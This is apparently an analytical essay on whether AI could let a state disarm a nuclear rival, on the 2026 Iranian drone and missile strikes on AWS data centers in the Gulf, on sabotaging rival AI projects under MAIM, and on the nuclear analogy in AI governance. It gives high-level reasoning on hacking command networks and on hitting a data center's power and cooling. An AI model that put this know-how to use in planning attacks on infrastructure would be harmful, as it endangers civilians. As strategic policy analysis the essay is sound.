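Radar satellites work at night and through clouds, and they have become much cheaper. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office studied a fleet of 21 large ones that would have cost $33 billion to $46 billion to design and build. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds small ones for $5 million to $10 million each, though Fetter and Sankaran estimate that each surveys only about a hundredth as much ground as one of the large satellites. On those figures, about 2,100 small satellites could match the large fleet's coverage for $10 billion to $21 billion. A rich country could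 therefore watch a rival's roads far more closely than before, even without any savings from AI.

The country that owns the launchers can respond with cheap countermeasures. It can hang netting over roads, hide trucks in tunnels, drive them faster or build decoys. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a missile launcher disguised as an ordinary freight truck, which no satellite could have picked out among the hundreds of thousands on Soviet highways. A country could also use AI to generate fake radio traffic and set up hundreds of false transmitters for every real one. During a crisis, it might also attack the satellites.

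A 2021 US Air Force test shows how tricks like these can mislead software. The Air Force trained a program to recognize a missile from one angle, then tested it on several missiles seen from almost directly above. The program was right about 25 percent of the time but reported a success rate of 90 percent. Image recognition has improved greatly since then, so the 25 percent figure is weak evidence about current systems. The false confidence is still a concern, because a country hiding its launchers will deliberately create conditions that the attacker's software has never seen.

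Launchers are more exposed than submarines, but neither Winter-Levy and Lalwani nor Fetter and Sankaran think that better surveillance alone would let an attacker find them all. The attacker would have to see through all of the defender's tricks at once, because any one that works could keep some launchers hidden.

### Attacking command systems

An attacker could try to stop a rival from ordering retaliation instead of destroying its weapons. The American command system has more than 150 parts, including warning satellites, radars and airborne command posts. AI might make some of the mobile posts easier to track. It would be little help against the deepest bunkers, some of them about 700 meters underground, because an attacker may already know where they are and the difficulty is destroying them.

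Hacking is the most plausible way for AI to undermine a rival's ability to retaliate, and Winter-Levy considers it the most uncertain part of the problem. Nuclear command networks almost certainly contain flaws, but they are among the best-defended networks in the world. They have backups that use different software and radio frequencies, and some parts may not be digital. The defender can also use AI to find and repair flaws. An attacker would probably need to stay inside the network for a long time, and a defender that discovered the intrusion might think a nuclear attack was about to begin.

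Pimpale doubts that hacking could disable a warning system outright. But he notes that Anthropic's Mythos model has shown how well AI can find software flaws, and he thinks attackers could use such flaws to delay a warning or make officials doubt it. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay that takes the prospect of superintelligence seriously, also expects attacks on command systems mainly to buy time. A few minutes or hours of confusion would let the attacker hunt down the remaining weapons.

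Even successfully cutting a rival's communications might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed Britain. The letter may order a nuclear response. Russia's Dead Hand had a similar purpose. In countries with such arrangements, losing contact with the capital could itself trigger retaliation.

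### Intercepting what is left

Missile defense looks hopeless against a full Russian or Chinese attack. The defender would have less than 30 minutes to detect the missiles, track hundreds of objects moving at about 20 times the speed of sound and hit the right ones. Winter-Levy mentions a possible American system that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

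Missile defense matters much more if a first strike has already destroyed nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons. Even a small defense can then be valuable, though decoys can make it nearly useless again. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* puts the current American defense at 44 interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. Suppose six warheads survive a first strike and arrive without decoys. The United States could fire at least seven interceptors at each, and if the interceptors succeed or fail independently, it would have about a 98 percent chance of stopping all six. If 38 convincing decoys accompany the warheads, there is only one interceptor for each object, and the chance of stopping all six warheads falls to about 3 percent.

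AI may help distinguish warheads from decoys, but it needs good data on the rival's decoys. The rival can hide its decoys or stage misleading missile tests. A country could also deliver a nuclear weapon without a missile, for instance by torpedo or by smuggling it across a border.

Pimpale thinks AI could overcome these problems by making interceptors extremely cheap. His argument relies on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the cost of a weapon with the cost of countering it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defender goes bankrupt first. If the interceptor costs only $100,000, it makes sense to build more.

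His own figures do not quite support this. He predicts that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, but cutting an interceptor's price from $10 million to $100,000 would make it a hundred times cheaper. A tenfold reduction would bring the price to $1 million, the same as the missile's, and decoys would still cost much less.

Even a tenfold reduction in cost would be difficult. At two American rocket companies that Pimpale examined, research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending, and making and launching the products makes up 31 to 51 percent. If AI did all the research and administration for free, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. Pimpale expects manufacturing to get cheaper too, since much of the price of parts covers design and testing. That is plausible, but a tenfold reduction would also require the cost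 of making and launching the products to fall by about 70 to 80 percent.

The defense would also need an enormous number of interceptors. Pimpale envisions about 100,000 in orbit. Because satellites circle the Earth, only a small fraction are in range of a launch site at any moment. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* says it would take more than 1,600 interceptors to reliably destroy one North Korean missile while its engines were still burning. If Pimpale's interceptors worked the same way, 100,000 of them could destroy about 60 such missiles launched together from one area. They could destroy fewer if the missiles burned faster.

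### Why 99 percent may not be enough

Suppose a country has 600 warheads, roughly China's reported total in 2026, and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. On average, six warheads would survive. If every attempt is independent, the chance that none survives is 0.99 to the 600th power, or about 0.2 percent.

| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
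|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | Practically zero |
| 99% | 6 | 0.2% |
| 99.9% | 0.6 | 55% |
| 99.99% | 0.06 | 94% |

To be 94 percent sure of escaping retaliation, an attacker could fail against at most one warhead in 10,000. Hardly any military operation has been that reliable, and this one would have to work on the first attempt.

But the chances of losing each warhead aren't independent. If all 600 depend on one command link and the attacker has a 20 percent chance of cutting it, the chance of no retaliation rises from 0.2 percent to about 20 percent, even though the attacker is no better at destroying warheads. Warheads also share vehicles. If the 600 are on 200 trucks and submarines, three on each, and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each vehicle, the chance that none survives is about 13 percent. A country can guard against this by spreading its weapons out and giving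 them separate ways of receiving orders.

A shared weakness can also hurt the attacker, which would probably use the same software to find many targets. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a new kind of decoy cuts the software's success rate from 99 to 80 percent. If that happened, 120 warheads would survive. This risk alone raises the average number of surviving warheads from 6 to about 12.

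The figure of 600 overstates how many warheads could be fired back after a surprise attack. Countries keep some warheads in storage, submarines spend part of their time in port, and Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, where an attacker knows to look. Pimpale therefore thinks a disarming strike would be most feasible "out of the blue", in peacetime. Suppose such an attack was certain to destroy everything in a known location, leaving 100 warheads on two submarines at sea. If the attacker had a 99 percent chance of destroying each submarine, it would have a 98 percent chance of destroying both, but that would fall to 25 percent if its chance against each were 50 percent.

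So the safety of a whole arsenal may depend on a few submarines. The findings of Sanchez and Stefanick are especially important here because they give no reason to think an attacker could get anywhere near 99 percent. A government that sees a crisis coming can also send more submarines to sea and move its launchers out of their garrisons, so the attacker would have to prepare without alarming anyone.

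The attacker also could not test whether its 99 percent figure was right. It could practice parts of the operation, such as following a rival's submarines for years, but it could not rehearse sinking them all at once, and the rival might save its best decoys for a war. Malware is even harder to test. Trying it on a real nuclear command network might look like the start of an attack, so hackers would have to practice on a copy. Winter-Levy points out that the copy would be only as accurate as their knowledge of a very secret system. A more capable AI could build a better simulation, but it would need spies or hackers to supply the missing facts.

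Conventional wars give militaries time to correct their mistakes. When Iraqi missiles broke up in flight during the 1991 Gulf War, the debris confused the American Patriot defense system, and engineers had to make eleven changes to its software before it worked properly. Fetter and Sankaran note that a nuclear war would leave no time for such corrections.

Lalwani imagines an adviser telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to risk American cities on that claim. Winter-Levy and Lalwani therefore seem right to argue that current and foreseeable AI does not make a disarming strike a reasonable gamble. Their argument is weaker for a leader who believes war is coming anyway, because that leader may prefer a poor chance of disarming the enemy to none.

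### How a threatened state might respond

A government that fears its arsenal is vulnerable will probably act before it has proof. Horowitz argues that beliefs about AI progress, as well as the progress itself, affect how much nuclear risk governments accept. Shanahan warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI able to find submarines reliably could weaken a country's confidence that it can retaliate. Aschenbrenner's prediction could therefore make the world more dangerous even if it is wrong, provided enough governments believe it.

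The simplest response is to build more warheads, submarines and launchers. This gives an attacker more targets to find, but it is expensive, and a rival may take it as preparation for an attack. If AI does reverse the cost-exchange ratio, each new missile will also cost more than the weapons needed to counter it. Moving launchers more often and faster makes them harder to hit, but also makes road accidents with nuclear missiles more likely.

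A government could also adopt launch on warning, firing when sensors report an attack and before any warhead has landed. The attacker would then hit empty silos, but a false alarm could start a nuclear war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a serious false alarm occurs every two years and that leaders with time to check have a 0.1 percent chance of launching by mistake at each alarm. The chance of an accidental war over 20 years is then about 1 percent. If having less time to check raises the chance of a mistake to 1 percent per alarm, the chance of war over the same period is almost 10 percent.

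Launch on warning may also be too slow for the attack it is meant to answer. Pimpale estimates that missiles fired from submarines near a country's coast could arrive within 10 minutes, while its leaders would need at least 15 to assess the warning and order a response. The government might then have accepted a risk of accidental war and still be unable to launch before the missiles arrived.

Computers that warn of attack can add to the danger. In 1983 the Soviet Union put nuclear forces on higher readiness during a NATO exercise called Able Archer. According to *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), bias in a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike contributed to the scare.

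Another response is to let more people order a launch. As far as the public knows, only the president can do so in the United States. Goldstein and Salib describe this as a possible single point of failure, because an assassination could leave the country unable to retaliate until it was clear who was in charge. If AI-guided drones made assassination easier, the government might give launch authority to military commanders as well. But if ten commanders could each launch on their own, and each had a 0.1 percent chance per year of doing so wrongly, the chance of a wrongful launch would be about 1 percent per year.

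Automating retaliation would be an even more extreme step. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) argue that countries that fear losing their ability to retaliate are the most likely to accept risky automation. Goldstein and Salib also mention a threat that no missile defense could stop. A weaker state could hide a large stockpile of nuclear weapons in a remote place and threaten to detonate it there. The detonation might cause a nuclear winter that harmed everyone, including the state that made the threat.

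These responses can reinforce each other even if AI could not carry out a disarming strike. If satellites show that a country is about to disperse its launchers, a rival may be tempted to strike them before they leave their garrisons. The first country, expecting this, has a reason to disperse even earlier or fire sooner. *Against racing to AGI* describes nuclear powers moving toward hair-trigger alert, where they have to take increasingly ambiguous signs of an attack seriously.

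A country can make its arsenal safer without making an accident more likely by buying more decoys, keeping more submarines at sea and repairing flaws in its command networks. It can also replace a few large warning and communication satellites with hundreds of small ones, which an attacker would struggle to destroy. Horowitz and colleagues point out that careful automation may give leaders more time by processing warnings faster. A frightened government may still choose launch on warning, because it can change its procedures much faster than it can build submarines.

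### If AI improves faster than states can adapt

The reassuring assessments mostly assume that defenders will have time to respond. Winter-Levy says the important comparison is between how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage and how fast a threatened country adapts. If the advantage comes first, the country is vulnerable until it adapts.

Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the United States became very good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt. Winter-Levy says the advantage was never large enough for a disarming strike, but the episode shows that a major nuclear power can fall behind for years in protecting its most important weapons.

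How much warning a country gets depends on whether its rival is building hardware or improving software. Filling the ocean with sensors or putting 100,000 interceptors in orbit would take years, and everyone would notice. Better software for analyzing images and recordings that a country already has could be introduced suddenly and kept secret. Mobile launchers and command networks are therefore the most exposed to a sudden threat, because software matters most there. For submarines, better software might extract more from existing sonar recordings, but it can't recover a sound that no sensor picked up.

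Pimpale estimates that a country with a large enough lead in AI could prepare a disarming strike in two to five years. But he says that beyond some point, better AI would not speed up research, because people would still have to run physical experiments. Factories and rocket launches take time as well.

Two to five years is enough time for many countermeasures, such as building decoys, digging tunnels and changing communications, though probably not for designing a new class of submarine. Pimpale replies that a country with better AI would find ways around each countermeasure faster than its rival could invent new ones. This objection is serious if the lead is large, but less so for the cheapest measures, because a net over a road hides the truck, and the attacker may need a completely different sensor to find it. Edward Geist has argued that some of these problems may be impossible for even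 extremely advanced AI to compute, though Winter-Levy would not go that far.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that nuclear weapons mainly give a country time, which helps only if the country can use it. The United States probably could not disarm China, because China has its own AI industry and would use it to protect its forces. Russia has a much larger arsenal but little AI, so its rivals might outgrow it until its government collapsed, as the Soviet Union's did. Smaller nuclear powers are the most exposed. Britain, for example, relies entirely on submarines, so it would lose its ability to retaliate if they could no longer hide.

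Governments may be slow to use a new advantage even if the technology improves suddenly. They would need to test it, rewrite their war plans and convince leaders to risk everything on it. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it was the only country with nuclear weapons, partly because its leaders did not want to start another war and thought the public would not accept one. Slow institutions are also a problem for the defender, since a defense ministry that takes five years to buy decoys may endanger its own country more than a clever attacker does.

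A country that could not protect its weapons in time might sabotage its rival's AI instead. Pimpale notes that it would have to do so early, because a rival with a large enough lead has already trained the AI that makes it dangerous.

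## What attacks on data centers can achieve

A state that decided to stop a rival's AI project by force would probably attack the data centers that house the project's computers. There was almost no experience of such attacks until 2026, when Iran, at war with the United States and Israel, hit several data centers in the Persian Gulf run by Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). These sites rented computers to banks, businesses and government offices, and Iran was not trying to stop a superintelligence. But the damage and the attempted repairs are still useful evidence about sabotage, because AI developers depend on similar buildings with similar needs for power and cooling.

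### The strikes of March 2026

The war began in February, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. On March 1, Iranian Shahed drones hit two AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI. For about a day, AWS said only that "objects" had caused "sparks and fire." It then confirmed the drone strikes. The strikes damaged the buildings, disrupted the power supply and in some cases led to water damage from firefighting, according to an AWS statement quoted in *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026).

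About 60 AWS services went down, as 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reported at the time. Customers of banks, payment companies, the ride-hailing app Careem and the delivery app Talabat had trouble. Some of the apps were working again within days. The news site EnterpriseAM also went down, and came back after its staff moved it to another AWS region and restored missing data from their own systems.

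AWS had planned for accidents but not for drone strikes. It divides each region into at least three zones, far enough apart that a fire or flood should affect only one and the others can take over its work. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the drones knocked out two of the UAE's three zones at once, so the standard backup plans failed. Customers elsewhere in the world noticed little disruption.

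At the end of April, 37 services in Amazon's UAE cloud region were still disrupted, and Amazon expected repairs to take several months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). On September 15, AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that most customers had by then resumed operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. AWS said it was replacing the damaged infrastructure but gave no date for reopening.

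### Later attacks and disputed claims

Iran announced more attacks than anyone else has confirmed.

| Date in 2026 | What Iran claimed or threatened | What others confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Attacks on AWS sites in the Gulf | AWS confirmed direct hits on two sites in the UAE and damage to one in Bahrain |
| March 11 | A list of 29 facilities as future targets | |
| March 31 | A threat against 18 companies | |
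| April 2 | Strikes on an Oracle data center in Dubai and an Amazon one in Bahrain | Dubai confirmed debris on an Oracle building; Bahrain had reported a fire at an unnamed company's facility on April 1 |
| July 21 | Destruction of Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles | Satellite images showed damage at two sites, but not how much |

News reports sometimes confuse two target lists. The first, from a news outlet affiliated with Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), named individual facilities in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE. According to CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, six belonged to IBM, five each to AWS and Microsoft, four to Google, and three each to Nvidia, Oracle and Palantir. The second list came from the IRGC and named whole companies, including Cisco and the Emirati AI company G42. The Modern War Institute at West Point places the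 second list after the damage to Oracle, but bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026) dates it to March 31, two days before Iran claimed to have hit Oracle.

The Oracle attack may have been very small. Dubai's media office first called the Iranian claim "fake news." A day later, according to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026), it said that debris from an intercepted weapon had fallen on the front of the Oracle building in Dubai Internet City, injuring nobody. The office has therefore confirmed minor damage to an Oracle building, but not a successful strike on a data center.

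The July attack was probably more serious. Amazon, Bahrain and the United States had not responded to Iran's claim when Kamiar (2026) reported it in *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*. A week later, Bloomberg compared Iran's satellite pictures with independent European ones. According to OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*, the European images showed damage at both sites Iran had named but were too coarse to show its extent.

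This affects how much damage to attribute to a few cheap drones. Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026), a report by the AFP news agency, attributes all the permanent losses to the March drones. But in March AWS reported damage to only one site in Bahrain, from a near miss, and by September it had lost several of its three sites there. The cruise missiles probably caused much of that loss, so the lost zone in the UAE is better evidence of what drones can do.

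Data centers in Iran also came under attack. On March 11, the day the first target list appeared, a strike hit one in Tehran linked to Bank Sepah, which held salary records for the IRGC and the Iranian army. CSIS says the strike disrupted pay for some Iranian forces, and cites a Jerusalem Post report that online banking stopped working at least temporarily. CSIS does not say who carried out the strike, though the United States and Israel were the countries bombing Tehran.

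### How the same attack can look different to each side

Iran gave several reasons for its attacks. In March it said it had wanted to find out how the sites supported enemy military and intelligence work. In April, bne IntelliNews quoted the IRGC as saying it was responding to the killing of Iranians by "disabling the terror machine." The July attack was a reprisal for American bombing of a nuclear plant under construction at Darkhovin, according to Iranian state media, as cited in Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*.

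Iran says these were mostly counterforce attacks. This claim has some basis, since the American military uses AWS. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* notes that the military runs the unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on AWS and has not said whether the strikes affected its operations. But RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the buildings it hit were used for any military work.

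The attacks make more sense as counter-value strikes. The Gulf states have spent years presenting themselves as a safe place for foreign technology companies, and a burning data center damages that reputation whatever is stored inside. RUSI adds that hitting large American companies might hurt the American stock market, and that attacks which stop ordinary people from paying for things remind them that a war is going on. Iran may have wanted all of these effects.

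Iran made its clearest threat of this kind in early April. In a video, a military spokesman warned that if the United States attacked Iran's power plants, Iran would destroy energy and computing infrastructure in the region, including that of companies with American shareholders. The video then showed a satellite image, captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight, though hidden by Google," of Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt AI campus that OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and others are building in Abu Dhabi.

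Iran threatened an AI project to protect its power plants, a goal unrelated to AI, though an AI developer could easily take this for a threat to sabotage its project. At the top rung of the MAIM ladder, a state instead threatens things unrelated to AI to stop an AI project.

Misreading an attack could be far more dangerous between nuclear powers. Suppose China destroyed an American data center because it believed a dangerous training run was under way there. If the same building also processed intelligence for the Pentagon, Washington might think China was blinding its forces before a wider attack. China might not have known about the military work, because cloud companies do not publish who their customers are or where they keep each customer's data, and they can move work from one region to another. RUSI mentions, for example, that AWS hosts the Maven Smart System, an American military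 system that Palantir built.

Keeping AI data centers apart from military and civilian infrastructure, as Delaney advises, would reduce this danger. Developers are already moving in that direction for commercial reasons. The Modern War Institute says companies plan to build 67 percent of new American data centers in rural areas, where energy is cheaper.

### The dispute over whether the sites were lawful targets

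Vincent Boulanin, who directs research on AI governance at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, thinks the March attacks probably broke international law. He says in *Data centres are the new target in modern warfare during Iran war* (Desmarais, 2026) that the sites were very likely purely civilian, and that the law protects such infrastructure unless there is proof that it supports military action.

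RUSI is less sure, because an attacker may be allowed to hit a data center that serves both civilians and an army, subject to the usual limit on civilian harm. That harm includes interrupted payments, destroyed records and the loss of other essential services, as well as deaths in the building. RUSI therefore thinks that hitting the Gulf sites would not necessarily have been justified even if they had been doing American or Israeli military work.

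Iran's first explanation weakens its own case. An attacker is supposed to establish that a site is a military target before striking it, but Iran said it struck partly to find out whether this was true. Under the 1977 protocol on civilian protection, attackers must also presume, when in doubt, that a normally civilian object is civilian. Iran signed but never ratified the protocol, so its lawyers could dispute whether that presumption binds Iran. They would have more trouble disputing the basic duty to distinguish civilian from military targets, which applies to every country.

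The same questions arise about the Tehran strike. Soldiers need their pay, but a payroll contributes to fighting much less directly than a command post does. A government that accepts the broad American view, which counts industries that sustain a war as lawful targets, could defend the attack more easily. Any government would still have to weigh the damage to the bank's ordinary customers.

A saboteur's legal position might be worse if the target were an AI project. A laboratory training a commercial model does not obviously contribute to military action, so the saboteur would have to argue that the model's future capabilities already made the laboratory a military target. In peacetime, the saboteur would first need a legal justification for using force.

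### How exposed the largest AI sites are

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that AI projects are easy to sabotage partly because they are so large, and the sites are getting bigger. According to the Modern War Institute, developers may train a model on more than 100,000 specialized chips, and a single training run could soon need a gigawatt, enough to power a city. Companies plan an 11-gigawatt campus in Texas, a 7.2-gigawatt one in Montana, and one in Utah with its own gas pipeline and a nine-gigawatt power station. A frontier project could therefore fit into a small part of one campus.

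Nobody can hide a site like that, but it would be hard to destroy. The Montana campus would cover 13,000 acres, about 20 square miles, so a few drones could hit only a tiny part of it. An attacker would do better to target equipment that the buildings share. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) explains that disabling cooling systems, transformers or generators can take a large computing cluster offline. The chips would survive, but nobody could use them until engineers repaired the equipment.

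Air defense is expensive compared with the weapons it has to stop. In Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era*, the energy executive Joe Dominguez asks who would insure a $20 billion facility that a $5,000 drone could take out. One drone would rarely be enough, but even a large number would cost far less than the facility. Suppose an attacker needs ten hits on power and cooling equipment. If the defenses stop 90 percent of the drones, the attacker has to send about 100, which cost $500,000. If they stop 99 percent, the attacker needs about 1,000, which cost $5 million, or 0.025 percent of the facility's value.

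Most data centers have guards, fences and cameras, which are no use against drones. James Shires, co-director of the British think tank Virtual Routes, told Desmarais that a country under missile attack would usually protect other things before data centers, and that refineries and desalination plants are often more attractive targets. A government that thought its security depended on an AI project would presumably give that project's data centers higher priority. But even defenses that work can't always prevent damage, as the debris on Oracle's building showed.

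Distance protects data centers in the United States and China better than those in the Gulf. Iran could reach the UAE with cheap drones, while a data center in Montana is thousands of miles from China. The Modern War Institute expects that being on home territory will protect most American and Chinese data centers from all but the most aggressive attacks. China could fire long-range missiles, but the United States might mistake them for a nuclear attack. China could also smuggle drones into the country beforehand, as Ukraine did in 2025 to attack bombers deep inside Russia. That would be cheaper and less likely to look like nuclear war, but it would take months of secret preparation, which the United States might discover.

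Another option is to build underground. The UAE is considering this, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that developers could easily bury such large and hot facilities. A partly buried site might still be worthwhile because it would protect the chips. Its power lines and much of its cooling equipment would remain exposed, so an attacker could interrupt computing but would find it harder to destroy the computers. Brookings warns that any hardening is costly and may fail against a long campaign of cheap drone strikes or attacks on the power supply.

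### How long an attack would delay a project

A training run is easier to protect than the data center it runs in. Developers regularly store copies of a partly trained model, and if one of those copies is in another city, they lose only the work done since the last copy. AWS permanently lost only data that existed nowhere else. The delay then depends mainly on how soon the developer can find other computers.

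The table shows some possibilities for a project with nine months of work left. The numbers are invented. Replacing destroyed computers takes a year, and a copy of the model survives in every case.

| What the attack does | Delay to the project |
|---|---|
| Destroys the only site, with no other computers available | 12 months |
| Destroys the only site, but after a month the developer gets half as much computing power elsewhere | 6.5 months |
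| Cuts power and cooling at the only site for three months | 3 months |
| Destroys one of four equal sites | 3 months |
| Destroys all four sites | 12 months |

Delaney counted sabotage as effective if it delayed American AI by at least six months. On these numbers, an attacker would have to destroy every site and leave the developer with little spare capacity to cause that much delay. Knocking out the power at one site would cause a delay much shorter than six months.

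Spare computers are scarce for now. One of Amazon's business partners told Haranas that people don't realize how little AI computing capacity is available, and experts told Axios that the Pentagon and other security agencies have little spare capacity to replace losses in wartime. But the computers are scarce because other customers are using them, and a government that considered a project vital could take computers from commercial users, much as governments have taken over ships and factories in wartime. The second row of the table seems more realistic for the United States than the first.

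Time would be a bigger problem than money in replacing a data center. Amazon has committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026, so a $20 billion site would cost about a month of one company's budget. A new site also needs chips, transformers, skilled workers and a connection to the electricity grid, and Brookings notes that the connection alone can take years in some parts of the United States. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a rival might lengthen the delay by blocking the supply of chips.

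The slow recovery in the Gulf is only a rough guide to how long repairs would take. AWS had not restored its damaged sites after six months, which suggests that repairs can take longer than engineers first expect. But Iran attacked Bahrain again in July, and a company has little reason to install expensive new equipment while missiles may still arrive. AWS could also send its customers to other regions, so it was in less of a hurry than a country racing to build superintelligence would be.

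Distributed training, which splits the work among several sites that regularly send each other updates to the model, would reduce what an attacker could achieve with one strike. Google trained an early version of its Gemini model across several data centers in 2023. Brookings says that location matters much less for training than for answering users' questions, because nobody is waiting for an immediate reply. Training may still go more slowly because the updates take time to travel. If spreading out cut efficiency by 10 percent, a nine-month project would take ten months. The extra month is reasonable if it avoids a year's delay, but a developer in a close race might not accept it.

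An attack on a training site would also leave finished models untouched. If a laboratory had already built AI systems that could do research, those systems could continue it on whatever computers the laboratory had left, including ordinary commercial data centers. The Modern War Institute estimates that running a model for users takes about half the power of a training facility, and this work is easier to spread across many places. Sabotage therefore works best before a project can automate its research, but this is also when a rival is least sure that the project is dangerous.

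Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a large data center is vulnerable, but it doesn't follow that a state could easily stop a rival's project. It could probably delay the project by some months, which might matter a great deal in a close race. If the leader was four months ahead, a six-month delay would put it two months behind, but it would then have the same reason to attack the saboteur. To stop a project for years, a state would have to keep finding and destroying new sites, which would be very hard to do without a war. A delay is more useful if the two sides use it to negotiate.

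### Why the threats did not stop the war

The Gulf strikes are a poor test of MAIM because Iran made no demand about AI. They are better evidence about counter-value threats, since both sides had something to lose and each had given the other some kind of warning.

American power did not deter Iran from attacking American companies. Iran claimed responsibility, which suggests that it wanted the Americans to know who had done it. But Iran was already under heavy bombing, so holding back would not have spared it much. A state at peace would have much more to lose by attacking the same buildings, so the threat of punishment would do more to deter it.

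Iran's threats were believable but probably too small to deter the United States. Iran claimed to have struck Oracle and Amazon within two days of threatening 18 companies. Yet if Iran's account is right, the United States went on to bomb Darkhovin, a nuclear power plant that Iran was building. It is unclear whether bombing an unfinished plant crossed the red line that Iran had drawn in April. Iran announced a reprisal against Amazon in Bahrain, not against the Stargate campus it had named. The United States may have decided that damage to a few companies was acceptable.

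Evidence on how attacks affect investment is mixed. *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) argued in May that Iran had tried and failed to create hesitation about the UAE's AI plans. That was before the July missiles and Amazon's announcement in September. Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had still not signed a lease for its gigawatt of capacity in Abu Dhabi. But that project was announced ten months before the first drone strike, so the war can't explain the whole delay. The Modern War Institute finds that investors are still putting money into Saudi Arabia and Oman.

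CSIS concludes that the United States should extend deterrence to its technology companies. Under its proposal, Washington would announce that it will treat an attack on the assets of critical American companies as an attack on the country, without naming the companies, and would meet the first test with decisive force. Like other American proposals to protect AI infrastructure, this would weaken MAIM. It would also force quick decisions on poor information. If the policy had existed in April, the first test might have been the incident in Dubai, and the president would have had to decide whether debris on the front of an office building justified war.

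## How far nuclear history is a guide

Writers on deterrence and AI rely mostly on nuclear history because states have rarely attacked computers with missiles and drones. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that the nuclear comparison has prevailed over dozens of others, including electricity and contact with extraterrestrials, and argues that it is misdirecting American policy. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and in 2025 the energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons thinks the comparison is useful as a warning against leaving huge decisions to one person. But releasing an AI model to the public, where the harm comes later from people who misuse it, has no nuclear equivalent.

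The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American think tank that works on nuclear strategy, also objects to the comparison. According to NIPP (2026), the United States and China both made a "category error" in their 2025 statements on AI by treating it as a class of weapons.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and takes a more favorable view of the comparison. The comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it can show that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

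### What made nuclear deterrence workable

Nuclear deterrence had several advantages that threats about AI mostly lack.

| Advantage in the nuclear case | How AI differs | Effect on deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites could count missile launchers | Better software changes what the same chips can do | Harms it |
| Nobody could mistake a nuclear explosion | A laboratory may build a superintelligence without outsiders noticing | Harms it |
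| Rivals had years to build forces that would survive | The time available is unknown, and tools for sabotage go out of date | Probably harms it |
| Governments owned the weapons | Companies own most leading AI | Mostly harms it |
| Weapons did their job without anyone using them | Unused AI produces nothing | Harms it |

Iskander Rehman, one of the RAND critics of MAIM, points out in an essay for the Modern War Institute that Cold War arms control relied on detailed knowledge of each side's arsenal. Even then, counting weapons was an imperfect way to measure each side's strength. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of missile launchers, and then both put more warheads on each missile. The problem is worse with AI. Suppose a treaty limits each side to a million chips, and better software doubles what a chip can do every year. After three years, inspectors would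 still count a million chips, but those chips could do as much as eight million could when the treaty began.

Even simple inspections were hard to agree on. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests but disagreed over the number of inspections. Washington wanted seven a year on Soviet territory, and Moscow would accept no more than three (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). That summer they banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the other's territory, and left underground tests legal. If AI follows this pattern, governments will first agree to limit chip factories and large data centers, and automated research will stay legal because nobody can see it from a distance.

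Nuclear explosions leave traces. After the first Soviet test, in August 1949, American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive dust on paper filters, and President Truman announced the test within four weeks. Rehman notes that some senior American officials still didn't want to believe it. He expects no comparable way to detect the first superintelligence, which people may recognize only gradually.

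Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) requires a state to detect a rival's AI project early enough to sabotage it. This is harder than what American air filters did in 1949, when they picked up fallout from a Soviet bomb that had already been tested. American intelligence had thought 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. The United States could tolerate that mistake because one bomb did not let Moscow dominate other countries. Under MAIM, a four-year error could leave a state too late to stop its rival by sabotage.

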